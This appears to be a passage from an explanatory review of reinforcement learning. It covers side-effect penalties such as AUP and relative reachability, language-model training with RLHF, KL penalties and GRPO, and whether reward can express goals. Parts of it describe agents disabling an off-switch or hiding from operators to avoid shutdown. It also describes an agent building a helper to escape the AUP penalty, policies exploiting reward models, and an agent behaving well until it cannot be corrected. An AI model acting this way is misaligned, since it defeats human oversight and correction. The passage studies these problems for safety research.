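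AUP penalises gains in auxiliary values as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, every auxiliary value falls to zero. Hiding from the operators keeps those values high, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, but a penalty on any difference from doing nothing does. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can also hinder useful changes.

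### What should the agent compare its actions with?

If the starting state is the baseline, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, so it is penalised. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which means this baseline gives it an incentive to prevent changes that would otherwise happen.

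Another baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every later step. The agent gets the highest return by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

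AUP uses a *stepwise* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on the latest step only. The agent is penalised once for each action, and undoing the rescue does not cancel the earlier penalty. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it lands, it would have broken whatever the agent did on the latest step.

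Turner and colleagues show how much a delay can shrink the penalty. Suppose people will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the best policy for the auxiliary reward would disable the switch on the next step. The unscaled penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. An *inaction rollout* remedies this by using a model of the environment to simulate several more steps of doing nothing after each option and comparing the results.

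### Results in small gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices with tabular Q-learning, averaging over 20 runs. On a scale where 1 is the intended behaviour and 0 the unwanted one, relative reachability and AUP scored 0 on the sushi task with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with the other two baselines. In another task, the agent had to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. Agents with no penalty, or with the penalty based on getting back to the baseline, scored 0, while those with relative reachability or AUP scored close to 1. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true goal. Like the reward searches described earlier, this requires a way to score the true goal.

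Turner and colleagues used five tasks, with 30 random auxiliary rewards and a weight of 0.67. The table shows which unwanted behaviours each agent avoided:

| Agent | Trapping a box | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Undoing a rescue | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
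| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction from the start | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The relative reachability agent used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences, so the results in the table reflect those choices more than reachability itself.

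In the box task, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect. The penalty's weight, λ, mattered more: small weights allowed side effects, and with any weight above 1 the agent never finished a task by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and makes the scaled penalty 1, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

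### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns earn the agent no points, and a careless agent destroys them. The side-effect score compares the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed if the agent had never acted.

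They trained agents with PPO and a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The next table gives the results for a building task in still surroundings and for a removal task in which some cells, called spawners, keep producing yellow cells at random. All scores are fractions of the maximum:

| λ | Building: task score | Building: green damage | Removal: task score | Removal: green damage | Removal: yellow damage |
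|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

No weight gave both a good task score and little damage. In the removal task, moderate weights reproduced the sushi problem in a larger world. The agent wiped out the yellow patterns because every new yellow cell counted as a change from the start.

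Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent next spent a million steps learning the q-values for this reward. It then trained on the task with the penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps, while the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. These are the results compared with PPO without a penalty:

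| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | 28% | higher |
| Removal, easy | about 75% | about the same |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

These reductions are impressive because the auxiliary reward was not designed around green cells. An agent penalised for changed cells did less damage than an AUP agent in two of the still tasks, but it usually earned no task reward when there were spawners.

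In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, agents with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, instead of 28%. The main experiment tested agents on the eight levels they had trained on. Damage tended to increase when agents trained on more levels, although it stayed below PPO's. Raising the final weight to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

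Adding auxiliary rewards did not help either. The method worked well with one but poorly with four or eight, the opposite of what the gridworlds suggested. Turner and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that auxiliary rewards built from a more detailed encoding were harder to learn and tended to come with more side effects, probably because the q-values were inaccurate. A penalty calculated from inaccurate values may discourage harmless actions and fail to discourage harmful ones.

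### Future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP preserve the agent's options, but neither derives its penalty from a reason why options matter. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from one such reason, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The paper assumes that the current task is followed by a future task of reaching one randomly chosen state. The agent earns an extra reward proportional to the average value of all the possible future tasks. Breaking the vase lowers this reward because it rules out every future task that needs the vase.

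On its own, this reward would make the agent grab the sushi in case a future task required it. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent, which starts the future task from the state that doing nothing would have produced. The real agent is rewarded for a future task only when both agents have completed it. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number. The real agent then gains nothing by saving the sushi, because the reference agent cannot reach a state that contains it.

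In environments without randomness, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it gives the agent no incentive to interfere, meaning that with the task reward removed, no policy earns more than doing nothing. Randomness complicates the comparison. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the visitor in those cases or break the vase itself in the others. It therefore has to be compared with a reference agent that meets the same chance events, and it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulator.

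The 2020 paper also returns to inaction from the start as the baseline, because rollouts do not solve every problem of delay. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. With inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door. To stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, the designer can reward it for every step on which the vase is intact instead of for the rescue.

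In a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, Q-learning agents without an extra reward pushed both boxes into places where nobody could retrieve them. Agents rewarded for being able to return to the starting state did the same, because collecting the first coin had already made returning impossible. Agents with exact future-task rewards trapped no boxes, while those that used a neural network to estimate the values trapped 0.53 boxes on average. In a version with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and agents using the approximate method trapped 1.04 boxes.

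### Unsafe inaction and helper agents

All these methods except the starting-state baseline need an action that counts as doing nothing, and in some situations that action is dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driving agent with a stepwise baseline might find it least disruptive to take its hands off the wheel. On a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car either.

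Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. Its purpose is to avoid penalising the agent for outcomes it did not cause. This works for the sushi, but whether it works for the car depends on when the baseline begins. If the agent started in a parked car, doing nothing from the start leaves the car parked, so a crash counts as a side effect. If the agent took over at full speed, the crash is part of the baseline. They leave the choice of baseline policy to others.

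A capable agent could also evade AUP by building a helper, because the penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve and does not apply to the helper. Suppose the auxiliary reward is for pressing a button eight steps away. Building a helper without moving leaves that distance unchanged, so it incurs no penalty. The agent can program the helper to stay out of the way if the agent ever heads for the button, and otherwise to complete the main task by any means. The agent then does nothing, which always has zero penalty under the stepwise baseline.

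Rollouts do not close this loophole, because the helper can be programmed to preserve the auxiliary values in the simulated future too. Using inaction from the start as the baseline restrains the helper somewhat, since the agent is still penalised if the helper changes what the agent could achieve. Including the helper's abilities in the penalty would require a definition of a helper, which might have to cover even a boulder rolling in the right direction. To exploit the loophole, an agent must be able to build the helper without changing its auxiliary values along the way, and none of the experiments above tested whether an agent could do this.

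### Tests with language models

Few researchers have tried penalties of this kind on language models. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also compares the q-values of acting and doing nothing, but it penalises only harmful changes and does not test a language-model agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to such agents. They give three reasons why the original is hard to use: it needs optimal q-values for every auxiliary reward, it has no principled way to choose the weight, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent does harm.

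Their method replaces the q-values with scores from other models. For each action, it adds up how much each of its scores differs from that of a cautious default action, multiplies the total by λ and subtracts the result from the action's usefulness. After each step, λ rises if the action was harmful and falls if it was not, much like the multiplier in a constrained MDP. If the default action is always harmless and every other action changes at least one score, the long-run rate of harm provably stays at or below a chosen target.

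Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty and similar concerns. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%. The average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the average reward was 39.5, not much above the 35 from always taking the default action. In a coding test, the rate of harmful changes also stayed close to the target.

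These experiments test the form of AUP's penalty more than its central idea, because the scores measure ethical concerns rather than what the agent could still achieve. The default action in the game was the one with the fewest violations, so the method already needed a way to detect violations. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare disasters.

Other recent work measures side effects in language-model agents without trying to penalise them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks that check whether an agent changes anything beyond what the user authorised, such as sending a message when it does not know which email the user meant. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts a coding agent's action as unintended if the user did not ask for it, a careful agent could have avoided it, and it violates normal expectations. Examples include deleting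 unrelated files and giving every user of a computer permission to change a file. A single command can reverse the change in permissions, so a penalty based on reachability would be very small. The penalty would be larger for permanently deleting temporary files, even if the user had asked for it.

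## How far does the training of language models follow this framework?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to imitate a huge collection of text. This stage is supervised, because the text contains the correct next token at every position. Most developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, and the terms of an MDP are easy to apply here. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. The policy is the model's probability for each possible next token. The reward is usually 0 until the answer ends, when the model receives a single score, and γ is usually 1.

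When the model only writes text, the environment just appends each token to the text so far, so the state contains the whole history, and the current state and the chosen token determine the next state. A model that runs programs or searches the web faces a more typical reinforcement learning problem, because its environment adds text the model cannot predict and the state may omit relevant information, such as the contents of a file.

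An agent that began with random actions would almost never receive a reward if it had to choose among about 100,000 possible tokens at each step and the only reward came after a thousand tokens. Training the model to imitate human text beforehand solves this problem, because the model then already gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can make those answers more likely.

### Rewards from people and rewards from checks

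For many requests, such as a letter of apology, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

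Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The trained reward model then scores millions of new answers in place of the human judges.

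OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method well known in 2022. People preferred answers from its version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Other tasks can be checked automatically. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code against a set of tests, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call these scores *verifiable rewards*. *TPPO* (2026) credits them with substantial improvements in how models reason through long problems. But a check of the final answer does not assess the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

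DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes both kinds of reward. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used rules that checked the answer and its format. It avoided reward models there because it found that the model being trained could exploit them over a long run. For general requests, where no such rule exists, it used reward models.

### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Developers therefore often penalise the policy π for moving away from a *reference model* π_ref, usually a copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, the objective is to maximise

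E(r(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers that π writes and β is the penalty's weight. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) ln (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the reference model is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and a program can apply the penalty token by token.

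We can work out the best policy exactly. Define

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln (π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z

If we put this into the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π∗)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is 0 only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the best policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

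Suppose one answer scores 1 more than everything else the model might write. The next table shows how likely it becomes under the best policy if its reference probability was 10%, and if it was 0.1%:

| β | Factor e^(1/β) | Starting from 10% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23.2% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 45.1% | 0.73% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 95.7% |

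A large β leaves the policy almost unchanged, while a small one puts nearly all the probability on the answer with the highest score. This is useful if that answer is correct, but the answer that starts at 0.1% could equally be strange text that the reward model scores too highly, and at β = 0.1 the policy would write it almost every time. An answer that has a probability of 0 under the reference model stays at 0 whatever its score.

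The KL penalty changes the best policy smoothly, whereas the robot's rescue penalty had no effect on it until the penalty reached a threshold. The best policy under the KL penalty is also stochastic, although an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. The difference arises because the KL penalty depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the state and action.

When an automatic check supplies the reward, there is less reason to stay close to the reference model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public training recipe from 2025, left out the penalty for moving away from that model.

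### Why many recipes dropped the critic

The early recipes used PPO, an actor-critic method, so they trained a value function, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic was typically a second network as large as the language model. It is difficult to predict from a partial solution whether the rest will succeed, and *VIMPO* (2026) notes that training is sensitive to how accurately the critic does so.

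Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every token in the first and last answers more likely and every token in the other two less likely.

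If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The method therefore works best on problems the model can solve some of the time.

In GRPO, the group average serves as the baseline, as in REINFORCE. It is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of one state, the prompt, and GRPO does not estimate the value of any later state. GRPO also does not use bootstrapping, which is one of the three parts of the deadly triad.

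*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the usual recipe had converged on baselines of this kind. It cites technical reports from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi team, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax, which describe training with no value network. These are all Chinese laboratories, and the leading American ones publish much less about their methods, so the agreement may not extend to them. It is also incomplete among published recipes, since Open-Reasoner-Zero and ByteDance's VAPO (2025) kept PPO's critic.

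### Credit for single steps

A long solution can be right for several steps and then go wrong. Suppose we knew, at each point in such a solution, the probability that the model would finish with the correct answer. With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, these probabilities are the state values, and each step's TD error is the change in value:

| Point in the solution | Chance of success | TD error |
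|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | |
| Sets up the right equation | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Finds a useful substitution | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 |

The errors add up to −0.5, the reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5. Training with an accurate critic would make the substitution more likely and the slip less likely. GRPO penalizes every step equally, so the substitution becomes less likely too. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points out that this treats a whole answer as if it were a single action. The misplaced penalty tends to average out, because a useful substitution will appear in more correct answers than wrong ones, but that can take many answers.

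One way to get the missing values is to stop at several points in a solution, let the model finish it a few times from each, and count the successes. VinePPO, presented in 2025, does this and needs no critic, though the extra completions take more computation.

Several projects from 2026 try to build a better critic instead. *Bringing Value Models Back* uses a language model that reasons in words before it estimates a value. *Le Critique* gives the critic information that the policy lacks, such as a reference solution or the results of the model's other attempts. This does not bias the updates, because a baseline can use any information that does not depend on the action, and the critic is needed only during training. The paper reports better training on several reasoning tasks. The critic in *TPPO* predicts how each part of an answer changes the log-odds of success, ln (p / (1 − p)), and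 adds up the changes. *TPPO* improved results in mathematics, scientific coding and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. *VIMPO* derives values from the policy, with no separate critic.

*Unlocking the Critic* takes a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes it, corrects its probabilities and continues training with the critic's estimates as the only reward. The paper attributes the instability of critics to how people optimise them. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) suggests that conventional critics fail partly because their design does not match how the policy uses earlier text.

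These findings come mostly from teams testing their own methods on problems with checkable answers, and a critic also has to improve training enough to justify the extra computation. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) offers a rival explanation for GRPO's success, arguing that training without a critic already assigns some credit within an answer. The calculation of how to change the network runs backwards through the attention links from later tokens to earlier ones, and the paper argues that this carries a signal similar to the gradient of a value function. If so, a critic has less to add than the table above suggests.

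Designers can also reward individual steps. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that one trained on human labels for individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. Using such a model as a training target is harder. DeepSeek listed process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts for R1 because steps were hard to define and check, and the policy could easily exploit the model that judged them.

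Step rewards can also give a long wrong answer a higher total reward than a short correct one, much as rewards for captures in chess can give a loss a higher total than a win. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, and a fixed estimate of the chance of success can serve as the potential.

### Sutton's criticism

Sutton thinks the approach behind language models is wrong from the start. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He does not count predicting the next token as a goal, because predicting a token doesn't affect which token arrives. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, and so no way to check whether what the model has learned is true.

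This describes the imitation stage well, but the later stage does have a reward. When Patel brought up models that solve olympiad problems, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it is closer to planning with known rules. He accepted that such a system is in some way given the goal of finding a proof. His objection is strongest for the physical and social world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

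He also objects that language models stop learning when people start to use them. They can use new text in a conversation, but as he says in Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, "the weights never change". In the same interview, his colleague Khurram Javed mentions the company Cursor as an exception, because it updates its code-completion model with data from its users. But it does this in large batches pooled from many people, so nobody can teach their own copy something specific.

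Sutton uses the value function to handle distant rewards. Patel asked how an agent could learn to build a company if the payoff comes after ten years. Sutton answered that progress raises the predicted chance of success, and that this rise immediately rewards the steps that produced it. GRPO would have to wait for the results of several companies started from the same position before it could reward any of those steps.

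### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton set out an alternative in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They divide recent AI into three periods: an era of simulation, which produced AlphaGo; an era of human data, which began with GPT-3; and an era of experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a system that learned by interacting with a formal proof system (summarised in TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They expect data from agents' own experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*).

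Their agents would have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, act through more than text, and plan using what they have learned about the world. The agents' rewards would be *grounded*, meaning they come from measured consequences. For an exercise plan, a grounded reward would depend on what happens to the person who follows it, rather than on whether a human judge says the plan looks sensible.

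Silver and Sutton recognise that users could not direct an agent whose reward was one fixed measurement. They therefore suggest using a neural network to choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for learning Spanish, on exam results. Optimisation would then happen at two levels. The agent would learn from these measurements day to day, and the user's reported satisfaction would adjust the choice and combination of measurements over time.

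Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on aligning brain-like AI, objects that this leaves the hard part unsolved. The network may be able to choose among rewards built from a hundred measurements, but this does not help if a very capable agent would do something terrible whichever one it maximised. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate and step count would get the most reward by forcing the user to exercise for ever, if it had the power. Adding a term for human distress would give the agent a reason to prevent signs of distress, which it could do without preventing the distress itself.

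Byrnes accepts that people can notice bad behaviour in today's systems and fix the reward, and he expects this to go on working for some time. He argues that it fails once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, because the agent can then behave well until nobody is able to change it. He also thinks that imitation gives language models some protection, since they inherit ordinary human tendencies from text that an agent learning mainly from its own rewards would lack.

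Byrnes illustrates the claim that every available reward is dangerous but does not prove it, and the claim depends on the agent having great power over people. He thinks a safe reward probably exists but that nobody yet knows what it is. He is right on the narrower point that user satisfaction, which sits at the top of Silver and Sutton's scheme, is the quantity whose design matters. They offer the scheme as a sketch, and Silver has said that he does not claim to have the answers.

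### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning while they act. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. The founders start from the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is too large for any system to learn everything beforehand. Unlike DQN, their algorithms do not store or replay past data.

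The main obstacle is that updating a network on one new example can erase what it learned before. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new random units that the network can use. In *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS), he adds a way for the agent to set its own subproblems, learn to solve them, and plan with models of the results. Javed thinks these methods could not simply be added to existing language models, which would need to be trained from scratch.

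The full architecture has not yet been built. Hu (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that Sutton told an audience in Shanghai that it could not be built immediately and that general AI might take 5, 10 or 20 years. In Jin (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton suggests that an agent should measure its own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward, as babies seem to do when they drop a toy that has become boring. This could help with exploration, but it does not answer Byrnes, because curiosity gives an agent no reason to care what happens to people.

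Silver has his own laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the laboratory's investors Huang and Lin, describes a plan to discover all knowledge from experience, without pre-training.

### Discovery and the proofs of 2026

Sutton has also argued that ordinary generative AI cannot make discoveries. He says that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones, and that a model that only generates text does not evaluate its output. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he exempts systems with a built-in test and names AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code among those capable of "true discovery".

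On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

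These results fit Sutton's account of discovery, since Lean supplies the evaluation. He similarly told Sequoia that planning works in mathematics because we know exactly how each operation changes the state of a proof. The results fit less well with his view that imitating people is the wrong place to start, because a system that began with human text has helped to prove something no human had proved. Sutton allows that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle. He predicts that methods based on experience will eventually overtake those that start from human knowledge, but the proofs do not test that prediction.

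In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that Claude could have done it alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself.

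That would still leave out much of what Sutton has in mind. A model can attempt the same theorem thousands of times from the same starting point and learn within minutes whether each attempt succeeded. A doctor can treat a particular patient's illness only once, may wait years for the result, and never sees what another treatment would have done. An agent in the doctor's position couldn't compare a group of attempts and would need another way to estimate the value of its actions.

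## Which goals can a single number express?

The reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. Testing it requires a definition of a goal that does not mention reward. If a goal is one desired policy, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. For a policy with one fixed action per state, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise, which makes the policy optimal. But to write this reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state.

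In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three richer definitions of a task. The first is a set of acceptable policies. The second is an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked. The third is an ordering of *trajectories*, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. An example of the third is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

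Orderings matter because agents often fall short of the best policy. On a grid with a goal and a fire, identifying the quickest route to the goal does not determine whether standing still is better than walking into the fire.

Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three definitions includes tasks that no *Markov reward* can capture. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state. To count a set of acceptable policies as captured, they normally require all of those policies to tie for the highest return and all other policies to have lower returns. For an ordering, the returns have to follow the same order.

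### Two states and two buttons

Their main example has two states and two actions. Suppose an agent alternates between a left room and a right room, whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and does not mind which goes where. Let the rewards be a for red and b for blue in the left room, and c for red and d for blue in the right room. The agent starts on the left, so the first two steps bring:

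| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Return from two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | a + γd |
| blue | red | yes | b + γc |
| red | red | no | a + γc |
| blue | blue | no | b + γd |

The agent repeats these two steps forever, so the full returns have the same ranking as the two-step returns. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn 10, the other two must earn 20 between them, so either both earn 10 or one earns more. Making both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the other two optimal too. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or how actions move the agent does not help.

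The Bellman optimality equation implies that, if every policy visits every state, the optimal policies are exactly those that always pick an action with the highest optimal value. A Markov reward can therefore allow several actions in one state, but it cannot make the right action in one state depend on the agent's choice in another. For the same reason, it cannot express the instruction to cross a grid in a single direction of the agent's choice. A reward that makes all four directions equally good in every cell makes wandering as good as going straight.

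A looser standard allows the acceptable policies to have different returns, as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to press blue in both rooms. Any reward that makes the other three policies tie for best makes this one tie with them, but a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue puts all three above it. The looser standard doesn't help with the original task, because the returns of its two acceptable policies still add up to the same total as the returns of its two unacceptable ones.

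### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy visits that pair. The algorithm first calculates these numbers of visits. The requirement that one policy beat another by a margin ε is then a linear inequality in the rewards, and *linear programming*, a standard technique, can find the rewards that give the largest ε. If no positive margin is possible, no reward can express the task.

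The program needs to compare a set of acceptable policies only with their neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each differs in one state from only eight others. Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. If the acceptable policies are better than all their neighbours, improving one of them this way can never lead out of the set, so the optimal policy must be inside it.

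The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, provided rewards can be any number. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding a reward function that satisfies a list of comparisons between policies is *NP-hard*, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the looser standard, and the expressible proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

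The Bellman equation would predict this result. If every policy visits every state, a reward can make two policies optimal and all others suboptimal only if the two differ in exactly one state. Two policies drawn at random from the 81 differ in exactly one state 10% of the time. But people seldom want a random set of policies, so the experiment does not show how often real goals cannot be expressed by a reward.

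Another experiment used the algorithm to design a reward for a slippery grid with a goal and a fire. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, Q-learning quickly found one of them, whereas the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. The designed reward contained a lot of information, because the algorithm computes it from a full model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies.

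There may also be a reward that expresses a task in each of two environments, but no single reward that expresses it in both. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms at random, and the designer wants it to take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In one building, action 1 means staying and action 2 means changing rooms, and in the other building their effects are reversed. The wanted policy leads to the first room in one building and the second room in the other, so no reward that depends only on the room works in both. A reward of 1 for taking the wanted action in each room does work in both buildings, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist even for rewards that depend on both state and action.

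### Five axioms

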